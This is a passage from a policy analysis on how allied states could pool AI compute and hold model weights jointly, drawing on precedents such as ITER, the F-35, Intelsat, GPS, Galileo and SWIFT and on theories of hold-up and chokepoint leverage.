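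LUMI AI Factory (2025) said most large access calls required some openness, and it hoped to keep using Finnish national schemes for companies that want to keep their results fully closed. The planned gigafactories should suit these companies better. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says users must be certain that their proprietary models will stay under their exclusive control and outside the jurisdiction of non-EU countries. That would be hard to promise an American customer, because US law would still apply to the customer.

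### Publication at CERN and licenses at ITER

CERN must publish its results or make them "generally available" in some other way, but it can delay doing so, and it holds patents and licenses some of its technology. The large experiments at its main accelerator generally start releasing their data about five years after collecting it. Most physics data would lose little value in that time, but a frontier model would be long out of date.

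ITER, the fusion project, allows more private ownership. A member or company that invents something while working on ITER can own the invention, but it must give every member a free and permanent license to use it in publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, it must offer the other members terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else. Licenses already granted remain valid after a member withdraws.

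ITER has separate rules for knowledge that a member brings to the project. The owner keeps it but generally has to license whatever the others need to build, run and repair the reactor, with special terms for trade secrets. A joint AI laboratory could use the same rules for training code, but they would be harder to apply to model weights. If a company contributed one of its models and the laboratory trained it further, nobody could later remove the company's contribution, so the two would have to agree in advance on who could use and sell the resulting model.

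### What F-35 partners did not get for their money

A country that pays a large sum toward a joint project may get little control over the result, as the F-35 fighter jet shows. Eight countries helped the United States pay to develop the jet. Britain was the largest foreign contributor, at about $2 billion. In 2006 it threatened to leave the program unless it got enough access to the technology to operate its jets independently. The two governments reached an agreement that December, but in 2009 a Pentagon official told Reuters that no partner would get the source code, the human-readable version of the jet's software.

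The partners can fly the jets, and some can prepare the data files that help the jets recognize enemy radar. British and Australian specialists do this in a laboratory at an American air base in Florida. The partners depend on the United States for changes to the main software. Israel, which joined on different terms, negotiated the right to add some of its own systems, so the limits depended partly on bargaining.

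Turkey lost much more when the United States removed it from the program in 2019 for buying a Russian air defense system. Turkey says it had paid about $1.4 billion for jets, but the United States did not let it take any of them home.

A state with a full copy of a model's weights would have more freedom than an F-35 partner, because it could change the model's behavior through further training. A state that could only send requests to the model would have less freedom than an F-35 partner, which at least holds its own aircraft.

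### Choosing who keeps the weights

A joint laboratory could publish its weights, give each member a copy, leave the weights with the host state, or entrust them to an international body. Or the members could let a company run the model and buy a service from it, with no right to the weights.

| Arrangement | Security | Equal access | Commercial value | If a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | No control over misuse | Equal for anyone with enough chips | Little income from licenses; free use by companies everywhere | It keeps the model |
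| A copy for each member | As good as the weakest member's | Good for members with enough chips | Members may undercut one another | It keeps a working copy, whatever the contract says |
| One host state | One main site to protect | The host has an advantage | High, if the host cooperates | Others lose the model if the host leaves |
| An international body | One or two sites, with staff who answer to all members | Set by treaty | High, with a single seller | It loses access; the others continue |
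| Service without copies | Depends on the company | Depends on contracts and priority | High, but mostly for the company | Its access can end the same day |

Open release suits research models and models no more dangerous than those already available. Juijn and colleagues propose a laboratory that would build on other developers' open models as long as these kept up with the best closed ones. If new models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, the laboratory would keep its own models closed and sell access to them.

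An international body is the fairest custodian for those closed models, though it still has to put its machines in some country. The EU's protocol on privileges and immunities gives EuroHPC some legal protection from its hosts. National authorities need permission from the EU's Court of Justice before they can seize the Union's property. Legal protection wouldn't stop a government willing to break the law, so the members would also need a backup in another country.

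The laboratory could give members copies of its older models as a fallback while keeping the newest in central custody. A stolen copy would be less valuable than the newest models, though still dangerous if it was good at finding software flaws.

### A key in five parts

Split-key custody lets members jointly store a model that no member can open alone. The usual method, which the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on school-level geometry. Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, for example, could use it to let any three of them unlock the weights together.

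1. The laboratory encrypts the weights with a secret key, which is a very large random number. For this example, the key is 7. Each state can keep a copy of the encrypted file, which is useless without the key.
2. A computer chooses a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 2x + 3x². It gives each state one point on the curve: (1, 12), (2, 23), (3, 40), (4, 63) or (5, 92). It then erases the key and the formula.
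3. Any three states can combine their points. Only one such curve passes through three points, so they can work out that it crosses the axis at 7 and unlock the file.
4. Two states can't do this, because many different parabolas pass through their two points. Real systems use much larger numbers and a special kind of arithmetic, so that two points reveal nothing at all about the key.

A spy who stole everything from the Italian and Dutch vaults still could not open the locked file. France could not open it alone either, even if it hosted the laboratory. If two members lost their points, the other three could still open the file. If France closed the site, the other four could unlock a stored copy and run it elsewhere, provided they had enough chips.

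The method also works if a member leaves. If the Netherlands left, the other four could create new points for themselves and destroy their old ones. Once three of them had done so, at most two old points would remain, including the Dutch one, which is too few to unlock the file. However, nobody can prove that a government has destroyed every copy of its old point.

The protection ends when the model starts running. Suppose Britain, France and Germany combine their points to start it at the French site. The file opens, and the weights load into the French machines' memory in a form the chips can use. An engineer with enough access could then copy them. If Britain later withdrew its consent, France could still run the copy without anyone's points.

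Some newer chips reduce this risk by keeping data encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the hardware. They also let a distant owner verify which software they are running. These protections help more against a dishonest administrator than against a host that can take the machines apart. In October 2025 researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that defeated such protections on Intel and AMD processors using less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. They showed that it could also undermine Nvidia's protections.

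The members could also run different layers of the model in three countries, so that no site had all the weights. Generating each token would then require a trip around all three countries. If each hop took 10 milliseconds, a thousand-word answer of about 1,300 tokens would take roughly 40 seconds longer. The arrangement would make the weights more secure but the model less reliable, because any of the three hosts could stop it.

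### More copies mean more ways in

RAND, an American research organization, defines five security levels for model weights. The budgets in the table, as Juijn and colleagues report them, are rough estimates of what the attackers could spend.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Attackers' budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional attacks on easy targets | $10,000 |
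| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state hackers | $10 million |
| SL5 | Most of those hackers' top-priority operations | $1 billion |

Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company had yet reached SL3, and that companies might need help from intelligence agencies to reach SL4 and SL5. Companies have since tightened their security. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic introduced protections against criminal groups and most insiders, but said they were not designed to stop states that specifically targeted the company.

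Juijn and colleagues want their laboratory to protect sensitive models at SL3 or SL4. It would start with SL3 for the weights and consider SL5 later. They expect a project of this size to attract attackers with budgets of $1 million to $10 million. By RAND's definitions, SL3 would not reliably stop the better-funded attackers. A laboratory with a frontier model would need at least SL4 from the start, and states would probably consider the model worth a top-priority operation to steal.

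Giving every member a copy makes the weights much harder to secure. Suppose each site has a 5 percent chance of losing control of the weights in a given year, and the risks are independent. With five sites, the chance that at least one does so is about 23 percent. The weakest site matters most. If four sites have a 2 percent risk and the fifth has 20 percent, the total is about 26 percent, and eliminating the risk at the four better sites would only reduce it to 20 percent. These percentages are invented, but the pattern would hold for any realistic ones.

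Juijn and colleagues would let governments into the secure part of the laboratory only if they met strict cybersecurity standards. This requirement is sensible, but it conflicts with equal access. A small state might pay its full share and still be limited to a remote service because it could not afford an SL4 data center. The other members could let it keep its copy of the weights at a secure site abroad, which would protect them but leave the small state dependent on the host country.

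### Who decides on release, military use and further training

Members can quickly stop offering a model as a service, but they can't recall weights that people have downloaded. So it makes sense to let a few members pause a model but require broad agreement to publish its weights.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or reject new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause, and the project would plan for a theft of its weights. The US government would run the project, and Congress would give the board its authority. An allied board would need similar authority from a treaty, or a member could ignore it.

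Military use is likely to divide the members. CERN rules it out, and EuroHPC JU (2024) required applicants in one of its AI calls to promise not to use their results for military purposes. Poland, which borders Ukraine, might refuse to pay for a powerful model that its army could not use, and Austria, which is neutral, might refuse to pay for any model available for military use.

A ban is also hard to enforce on people who have the weights. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military links had built a tool on one of Meta's Llama models, although the model's license prohibited military use. A laboratory that offers its model only as a service can at least look for forbidden requests and close the accounts that make them.

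Further training raises the same difficulty. In 2023 researchers used one GPU and less than $200 to remove most of the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights. A member with its own copy of a joint model could secretly do something similar, whatever the board had decided.

Split keys can enforce some of these decisions, but only if the number of keyholders needed to unlock the weights matches the voting rule. If the treaty required all five members to approve publication but any three could unlock the weights, those three could publish the model anyway, and the other two could only complain or sue. Requiring all five key shares would prevent this while the weights were in storage, but losing one share would lock the file forever, and any member could block the others from using the backup in an emergency.

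## Intelsat, GPS and Galileo as precedents

Allied governments faced a similar choice over satellites. In the early 1960s only the United States had developed and launched communications satellites, according to the US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written before the first talks with Europe. Its allies later shared ownership of Intelsat, an American-led system. They also came to rely on the Global Positioning System (GPS), which the United States owns outright, and Europeans then built their own, Galileo.

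### Intelsat's first bargain

Intelsat began in August 1964 as an agreement among the United States, Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to build a single global commercial satellite system. Its satellites relayed telephone calls and television between ground stations that the members owned. The United States took part through Comsat, a private company that Congress had created in 1962. Telecommunications carriers owned half of Comsat and the general public owned the rest. The US president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

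Each Intelsat member's quota set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) put the cost at $200 million. Comsat, the American participant, had the largest quota at 61 percent, or $122 million, followed by Britain at 8.4 percent, or $16.8 million. The quotas followed forecasts of each country's long-distance telephone traffic. These included long domestic calls, so traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share.

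Members also paid for the channels they used, all at the same rate. Part of the rate covered running costs, and the rest went back to members in proportion to their quotas. If this second part came to $20 million a year, a member with a tenth of the quotas and a tenth of the traffic would pay $2 million of it and get $2 million back. If it sent a fifth of the traffic, it would pay $4 million and still get $2 million back. A member that had forecast too little traffic therefore paid the others for the extra channels.

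Comsat, the largest member, could pass ordinary decisions alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, required at least 12.5 votes more than Comsat held. Britain and France together had 14.5 votes, so Comsat could pass these decisions with their support. All the members other than Comsat had only 39 votes in total, so they could not pass anything without it.

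On some urgent matters, the margin fell to 8.5 votes if members had not agreed within 60 days. Britain had just under that, with 8.4, but Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the Europeans could not block the system indefinitely. New members could take no more than 17 percent of the quotas in total, which kept Comsat's share above half.

Comsat also managed the system under the supervision of a committee of members. Contracts went to the best offer, and Comsat tried to spread them among the members only when bids were comparable. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), companies outside the United States won none of the work on the first satellite, 3 percent on the second generation and 6 percent on the third. Their share of the fourth was 28 to 37 percent.

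According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the study behind its plan for a joint AI project, European governments considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat but realized that their technology wasn't good enough. By joining, they got access to the technology, some influence and a promise of new negotiations. The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to accept ground stations. The first satellite was in orbit less than eight months after the Intelsat agreement was signed, and the system reached every inhabited continent in 1969.

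### How the members reduced American control

The permanent agreement followed in 1971 and took effect in 1973. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations, 1981) tied each member's investment to its actual share of the traffic. A country that used the system more had to buy a larger stake in it, and usually gained votes as a result.

No member of the new board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, however much its country used the system. Important decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four members, or the support of all but three members, whatever their share of the votes. With 40 percent, the United States could block the first route alone but needed at least three other members to block the second. Comsat kept a management contract for six more years, but an international director general had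 to take charge by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat for the rest of the contract.

The United States had expected to lose influence. Forethought argues that the country accepted this in return for speed and control over the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite. The United States wanted satellites that stayed above one point on the Earth, because these could serve poor countries with simpler ground stations.

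The 1971 agreement also required a member that wanted a separate international system to consult the other governments first, to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. Intelsat had to cover its own costs, while governments could subsidize a regional system that took its busiest routes. But the members could only make recommendations, so a government could legally go ahead against their advice.

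### Symphonie and the power to refuse a launch

In 1967 France and West Germany merged their national satellite plans into Symphonie, a pair of satellites that could each carry two television channels or several hundred telephone calls. They split the costs and contracts equally, apart from a small share for Belgium. The CIA reported in 1970 that the cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million. Keeping the contracts equal had repeatedly forced the partners to reassign work, which delayed construction.

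The United States could not forbid Symphonie, but it had the only reliable rockets available to Western Europe. In *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), the White House's Office of Telecommunications Management called launches "the one area where the United States can protect its commitments" to Intelsat. It opposed promising even Canada a launch for a domestic satellite, because France would then ask for the same.

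NASA offered to launch Symphonie if France and West Germany agreed that it was experimental. A French official complained to American diplomats that this condition seemed to exclude regular government traffic. The two countries preferred to wait for Europa II, a rocket that several European countries were developing together.

By 1970 Washington also wanted European money for the space shuttle and other projects to follow the Moon landings, and hoped Europe would give up its own rocket. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* reported that the Europeans would do so only if the United States promised to launch their regional communications satellites. Washington had offered such a promise in October 1970, except for satellites that Intelsat's members found harmful.

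Comsat objected, and the State Department narrowed the offer. In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, U. Alexis Johnson told Comsat's president that a satellite would now need the support of two-thirds of the members. If 75 countries voted, opponents would need 50 votes to stop a launch under the original offer but only 26 under the new one. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" that a satellite could win a two-thirds vote if the United States opposed it.

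The position softened again later that year. NASA's deputy administrator, George Low, recorded in *Items of Interest* (1971) that Johnson now proposed to guarantee a launch if two-thirds approved, or if the United States had no objection. President Nixon's *Launch Assurance Policy* (The White House, 1972) promised to launch any country's peaceful satellites if they were consistent with international arrangements, though governments could still disagree about what the Intelsat agreement allowed.

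The Europa II rocket failed on its only flight, in November 1971, and Europe canceled it in 1973. That left the Franco-German Symphonie satellites without a rocket. France and West Germany accepted American terms in a June 1974 exchange of notes, listed in the Treaties and Other International Acts Series (1974). The satellites were launched from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* says the contract allowed experimental and humanitarian uses but no commercial ones. The two governments therefore could not sell service on their own satellites.

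European governments had meanwhile approved a new rocket, Ariane, in July 1973. The American conditions strengthened the case for it, although France also wanted greater independence from the United States and work for its rocket industry. The final Symphonie terms cannot have caused the decision, because they came a year later. Ariane first flew in 1979 and had most of the world's commercial launch business by the early 1990s. American launch policy had protected Intelsat for a few years and helped create a competitor for American rockets.

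### Competition and privatization

Regional satellite systems competed with Intelsat in the 1980s, and fiber-optic cables took much of its telephone traffic in the 1990s. The United States also began to allow private American competitors. According to a policy text that JAXA reproduces, the United States planned to limit the harm to Intelsat by letting these competitors sell or lease capacity but not connect to public telephone networks.

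Intelsat had to charge the same price for the same service everywhere. When competition forced it to cut prices on busy routes, it also had to cut them for poor countries with few alternatives. Forethought argues that Intelsat lost the support of its rich members as a result, and that the end of the Cold War removed much of the United States' reason for backing it. The members privatized it in 2001.

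ITSO, a small intergovernmental body with 149 member states (ITSO, 2026), still oversees the public commitments that came with privatization. The private company received the right to use orbital positions and radio frequencies that the members regarded as their common heritage. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) says that several of these positions have been lost in recent years. In one case, the national authority responsible asked to cancel the registration four days before stronger protections took effect.

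### GPS, a free service with one owner

GPS satellites broadcast time signals. A receiver works out its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from at least four of them. Receivers send nothing back, so another billion users would not add to the cost of running the system, and its operator does not know who they are. The US military runs GPS, and American taxpayers spend more than $1 billion a year on it.

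The United States designed GPS for its armed forces. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan offered GPS free to civil aviation once it was ready. But under a policy called Selective Availability, the military deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, which limited civilian receivers to an accuracy of about 100 meters. American forces and approved allies used a much more precise encrypted signal. Allies needed American agreement and a continuing supply of codes to use it, so Washington could give them a better service without giving it to everyone.

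Selective Availability was of limited use. During the 1991 Gulf War, American troops had too few military receivers and relied on civilian ones, so the military switched the errors off. In peacetime, ground stations at known locations could measure the errors and broadcast corrections to nearby users. The US Coast Guard ran such a network, so one part of the government was undoing the work of another. President Clinton ended the policy in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved to 20 meters or better overnight. The United States later said its next generation of satellites would not have the feature.

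Most users accepted their dependence on GPS because it was free and anyone could make a receiver. They were also partly protected because American airlines, banks and telephone networks used the same civilian signal, so Washington could not switch it off worldwide without hurting its own economy. It could jam the signal in a limited area, but that was a wartime measure and a poor way to put pressure on an ally. Military users faced a greater risk of losing access. Indian officers have said that the United States refused India GPS data during its 1999 conflict with Pakistan, and India later built its own regional navigation system.

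### Why Europe built Galileo

European governments had no say over GPS, and the European Commission proposed an independent civilian system in 1999. Supporters wanted a signal that Europe controlled, work for European companies and a share of a growing market. French President Jacques Chirac warned that relying on the United States for such technology would turn European countries into vassals.

The United States first argued that Galileo was unnecessary. It also objected on military grounds, because one of the planned European signals overlapped with a new encrypted GPS signal. American commanders wanted to be able to jam Galileo locally in a war while their own troops continued to use GPS. They could not do that if the two signals shared frequencies.

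An agreement in June 2004 settled the dispute. Europe chose signal designs that kept Galileo's signals separate from the American military signal. Both sides adopted a compatible design for their free civilian signals, so a receiver could calculate its position using satellites from both systems. The United States could still jam Galileo in a war zone, and it accepted that Europe would have its own system.

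Galileo was supposed to cost a little over €3 billion and begin service in 2008. Private companies were to pay for most of the deployment and recover the money from users. But few customers would pay for a service close to what GPS offered for free, and negotiations with the companies collapsed in 2007. The EU took over the funding. Galileo began offering services in December 2016, and by 2020 it had cost around €10 billion.

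Galileo relied on other countries' rockets for many of its launches. Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Europe's use of Russian Soyuz rockets in 2022, while Ariane 6 was behind schedule. The Commission signed a €180 million deal with the American company SpaceX in 2023, according to The Parliament Magazine's *The EU's space ambition has a rocket problem*. Europe thus controlled its navigation signals for years before it could reliably replace its satellites. CSIS's *Strategic Ambition vs Structural Dependency* finds that Europe still depends on American space capabilities despite its investments.

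### Britain and the secure service

Galileo has an encrypted Public Regulated Service for police, armed forces and emergency services. It is harder to jam or imitate than the open signal. Each EU member state decides which of its authorities can use the service, within common security rules. A country outside the EU needs a special agreement to use it.

Britain had contributed more than €1 billion to Galileo, and a British company had built the navigation equipment for over 20 of its satellites. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the Commission said British companies could no longer work on the most sensitive parts. Britain could negotiate to use the secure service but would lose its role in developing it. Britain had helped write the rules for non-members while it was still a member.

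The British government replied that its armed forces could not depend on a system whose security they could not check. It gave up on the secure service in 2018 and considered building its own satellites for an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped that plan in 2020. Britain did not get its contribution back. Phones in Britain can still use Galileo's open signal, which is available worldwide.

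CFG's proposed AI laboratory could repeat Britain's experience with Galileo, because it would have Britain, Switzerland and Canada as partners but an EU legal form. Those countries could pay for the laboratory and later be denied access to its most capable models under EU security rules. The founding law would need to guarantee their access and specify what happens if the security rules change.

### How satellites compare with AI compute

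The three systems resemble AI compute in different ways. The table uses the cost estimates for a joint laboratory by CFG and Leicht.

| Feature | Intelsat | GPS and Galileo | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another user | Low until the satellite is full | None | Chip time for every request |
| Obsolescence | Early satellites had design lives of 1.5 to 7 years | Satellites often last well over a decade | Leading chips stay in frontier use for about 4 years |
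| Commercial rivalry | Little at first; members were also the customers | None over the free signals | Companies already sell competing models |
| Cutting off one country | Possible through ground stations or launches | Hard for open signals, easy for encrypted ones | Easy for online services, hard for installed chips |
| Cost of an alternative | Almost $130 million for Symphonie by 1970, plus a rocket | Around €10 billion for Galileo by 2020 | €31.5 billion over three years to $500 billion over four |

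Intelsat is the best model for sharing computing hours, because satellite channels, like chips, are limited. As in Intelsat, members could own a cluster in proportion to their use, adjust their shares each year and pay the same hourly rate. This formula would be harder to apply to a training cluster, because telephone traffic was fairly steady, whereas one member might need half the cluster for three months and very little afterward.

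Model weights are more like the GPS signal, since giving them to another country costs almost nothing. They are also safer from interference, because a developer can't degrade a copy it has already handed over, whereas the United States could degrade the GPS signal for everyone. But the chips needed to run the weights cost far more than a GPS receiver.

Intelsat's timetable would be much too slow for AI. Its first satellite could carry 240 telephone calls at once, and about thirteen years later COMSAT (1978) put the capacity of a satellite at 6,000 calls, a 25-fold increase. The compute behind frontier models grows fivefold a year, so it increases that much in two years. Allies could wait until 1969 for talks on a fairer Intelsat agreement because most of the system's growth was still to come. Allies who accepted similar terms for a joint AI laboratory would want to renegotiate after a year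 or two, but by then the United States might be further ahead and have less reason to make concessions.

Intelsat also started before anyone else had a commercial system, and its members were mostly national telephone operators with monopolies at home, so they brought their own customers. A joint AI laboratory would have to win customers from American companies with better-known products. Galileo's failed private financing is the closer precedent. If American models remain cheap and easy to get, few businesses will pay extra for an allied model just in case, so governments would have to cover most of the cost.

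In the 1970s, other countries could build satellites but needed the United States to launch them, and it used that dependence to limit what they did with the satellites. It could attach similar conditions to AI chip exports today. Europe responded to the launch restrictions by developing the Ariane rocket, which took six years from approval to first flight and drew on long experience with rockets. A European AI chip would be harder to establish, because Ariane only had to put a satellite into the right orbit at a reasonable price, while a new chip would have to compete with Nvidia designs that improve every year or two.

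Cutting off an ally is also much easier with AI services than with GPS. An American company can close one customer's account and keep serving everyone else. Americans lost access to Fable 5 along with foreigners in June 2026 only because Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality. A company with better identity checks could cut off foreigners alone, and allies would lose the protection of sharing a service with Americans.

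### Whether an allied model could coexist with American ones

Galileo has been useful without replacing GPS. Most new phones use both, and the extra satellites help in cities, where tall buildings block part of the sky. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, receivers that also used GPS kept working. The same arrangement would protect European users if GPS failed.

Governments could get similar protection for AI by requiring their software to work with at least two models. A tax office could normally use an American model and switch to an allied one during an outage or a dispute. It would have to test both regularly, because two models can answer the same question differently, whereas GPS and Galileo should give almost the same position. The two clusters behind the models also could not easily work together on one large training run, unlike GPS and Galileo satellites, whose signals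 receivers combine to calculate each position.

The 2004 agreement is a useful precedent for dealing with American objections. Europe changed a technical design that threatened US military plans but kept Galileo. Allies building a joint laboratory could offer strong protection for the model weights and strict controls on where the chips go. That might satisfy Washington if its concern was security, but it would do little if Washington mainly objected to a new competitor for American companies.

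Galileo opened eight years behind schedule but still gave its users excellent positions, because the task of satellite navigation had hardly changed. An AI cluster that opened even three years late would be far too small for the largest training runs. Keeping up would also cost much more. The EU set aside about €9 billion for Galileo and a related system for 2021 to 2027, or about €1.3 billion a year. CFG's laboratory would cost eight times that each year, and Leicht's more than eighty times.

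## Whether pooling strengthens the coalition or deepens dependence

An American data center in Japan gives the allies more combined computing power, but it also gives Japan more to lose in a dispute with Washington. Supporters of pooling emphasize the extra computing power, while critics emphasize the risk of dependence. Both sides make some claims that are much stronger than others.

### The case for strength

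Supporters of pooling point to the limits on building in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report an estimate that the American grid gained only about 50 gigawatts of steady generating capacity between 2000 and 2023, while AI data centers worldwide may need over 100 gigawatts by 2030. Legislators in several U.S. states have proposed blocking new sites. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* argues that such constraints make the Gulf states "increasingly indispensable". So far, however, these constraints have not pushed much construction abroad, and the American share of new compute has risen, so allies can't yet bargain as if the United States had nowhere else to build.

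A company's investment may also give its host country leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect a company that has already built in a country to be easier to bargain with. They compare compute to oil, arguing that a bloc with even a single-digit share of the world's supply could do real damage by credibly threatening to take it offline. The EU's share is nearly 5 percent. But a host that closed an American data center might also cut off its own hospitals and businesses.

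Shared assets should also make it more expensive for allies to cut each other off. A company earning almost $200 million a month from a data center has a strong reason to lobby against it. That may discourage small disputes, but the June 2026 order went ahead even though it stopped Anthropic from selling its best public model anywhere.

Finally, supporters point to the coalition's combined size. China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States and 1,900 in India. With the EU, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Britain and Australia included, the democracies generated well more than China. That lead would matter most if electricity became the main limit on AI. Even without its allies, the United States already leads China by a wide margin in chips. The combined total also doesn't measure how much of it each ally could use.

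### The case for dependence

The critics' best argument is that the chips, software updates, operators and models mostly remain American wherever the data center is located. Even Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who favor a coalition, accept this.

Critics also expect local alternatives to lose customers and staff. Brookings warns that switching becomes harder as data builds up in one company's systems and workers learn its tools. Gaia-X, a European project to connect cloud providers, spent years on standards without producing a rival to the American companies.

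Governments could use procurement to address this. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, and one percent of that would be €20 billion, nearly twice the annual cost of CFG's proposed laboratory. There is also still talent to draw on. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Bringing them together would still require good salaries and enough chips.

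Competition between hosts is harder to prevent. India offers foreign data center operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. If only Canada demanded reserved computing time, a company could build in Finland instead, but it would have trouble avoiding the demand if India, Canada and Finland all made it. EU members compete in the same way to host the gigafactories.

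### When sunk investment favors the host

In what economists call a hold-up problem, one party has to invest before the final terms are settled. Once it has spent the money on something worth much less elsewhere, the other party can demand a better deal.

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon applied this idea to multinational companies in what became known as the obsolescing bargain. As Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, a company choosing where to open a mine can play governments off against one another, but once it has built the mine, the host can raise taxes or seize it. Chile nationalized the copper mines of two American companies in 1971. Kennecott, which had cultivated allies in Chile and abroad, received almost full compensation, while Anaconda received none.

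Factories gave their hosts less leverage. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Power could shift toward the host when the technology was mature, but when the technology kept changing, the shift was very slow and the company could even grow stronger. The study is old and covers only developing countries, but its reasoning applies well to data centers.

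At the Abu Dhabi price, a 100-megawatt site costs $3.8 billion, of which about $3 billion is equipment. The host has the most leverage just after the chips arrive, but it has much less time to use that leverage than the host of a copper mine does. If the equipment loses value evenly over four years, it is worth about $1.5 billion after two years and nothing after four. The company must then decide whether to spend about $3 billion again to replace it, and the host has to persuade the company to stay.

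Hold-up can also work against allies that invest in the United States. South Korea can't move its Texas power plant to Korea if the plant's customers demand cheaper electricity, so it has more bargaining power before each payment than after it.

### When a chokepoint favors the supplier

A supplier's leverage comes from what the customer still needs. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because newcomers want to connect to the hubs with the most connections. A state with authority over a hub can collect information passing through it (their "panopticon effect") or cut others off (their "chokepoint effect"). To do either, the state also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. If the hubs are in several countries, those countries may have to act together.

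Their history of SWIFT, which carries payment instructions between banks, is especially relevant to pooled compute. In the 1970s a large New York bank developed its own messaging system. Competing banks worried about depending on it, so a group of European and American banks built SWIFT together and based it near Brussels. By 2016 SWIFT served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

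SWIFT solved the banks' original problem but gave governments a new chokepoint. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks, although European governments still supported the deal. SWIFT's joint ownership and Belgian headquarters did not prevent this, because SWIFT and its member banks were exposed to American sanctions.

Farrell and Newman found that Washington could obtain information from American internet companies but lacked the institutions to make them cut off other countries. Washington has now used export law to make companies cut off other countries' access to AI models, though the legal basis is disputed.

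In hold-up theory, a host has leverage when the supplier has paid for something it can't move and the host can run it without the supplier's help. A data center's land, building and grid connection fit this description. Its chips, updates and models are closer to what chokepoint theory describes, where the supplier has leverage because the host keeps needing new things that nobody else sells. Since the equipment makes up most of the cost and ages quickly, the supplier should usually have the advantage. Hosts would gain leverage if progress in chips slowed and a machine stayed competitive for ten years.

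### What would still work after a cutoff

Suppose Washington barred American companies from supplying an ally with chips, spare parts, software updates, cloud accounts and models, which would go much further than the June 2026 order. The table assumes that nobody disables chips remotely, that operators of American-owned sites obey the ban, and that a tenth of the working chips fail each year and are not replaced.

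| Arrangement | After a day | After a year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firm's data center in an allied country | Local users lose their accounts and models; the building still has power | Some chips may work if the host takes over the site and can run it | The building and grid connection remain useful, but the host needs other chips |
| Allied money in the United States | The site works for American users; the ally loses any computing time in its contract | The ally may still receive income if Washington allows payments | Power plants still work, but the chips are due for replacement and the ally has no use of either |
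| Machines that states bought together | Almost everything works, because a public center runs the machines | About 90 percent of the chips work, with growing security and repair problems | About 66 percent of the chips work, mainly for science and smaller models |
| Joint laboratory with its own machines and weights | It can run and train its own models | About 90 percent of the chips work, and staff can still improve the models | About 66 percent of the chips work; the staff's knowledge is still useful, but frontier training is unlikely |

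Ownership could change these results. Stargate UAE would have a better chance than most hosted sites, because G42 probably owns its chips and would not have to seize them. A joint laboratory that rented American cloud servers would lose them on the first day. It could continue only if it had stored its weights elsewhere and could find other chips.

For essential services, owning the machines makes a large difference in the first year after a cutoff. A hospital running an older model on a EuroHPC machine could keep using it, while an otherwise identical hospital that relied on an American service would lose access overnight.

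Ownership helps much less with frontier development. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be 625 times as large after four years. A laboratory that had matched the leaders at the start would have about a thousandth of the computing power it needed. Even if the runs only doubled each year, it would have about 4 percent. To stay near the frontier, the allies would need a source of new chips or a way to make Washington resume sales.

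### Whether ASML gives Europe leverage

Europe's most obvious source of leverage is ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. But ASML depends on the United States. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the machines' light source in San Diego, and ASML makes the machines under a license from the US Department of Energy.

In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested this leverage by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about talks between 2022 and 2024 on ASML's sales of older machines to China. The United States wanted tighter limits, and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to restrict the more advanced of these machines.

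The Dutch seemed to win some concessions. Washington restricted its own equipment makers first, and ASML had time to ship more machines. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. But the two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, and Washington objected when it learned of the extra shipments. In October 2023 it extended its own controls to less advanced machines made in the Netherlands.

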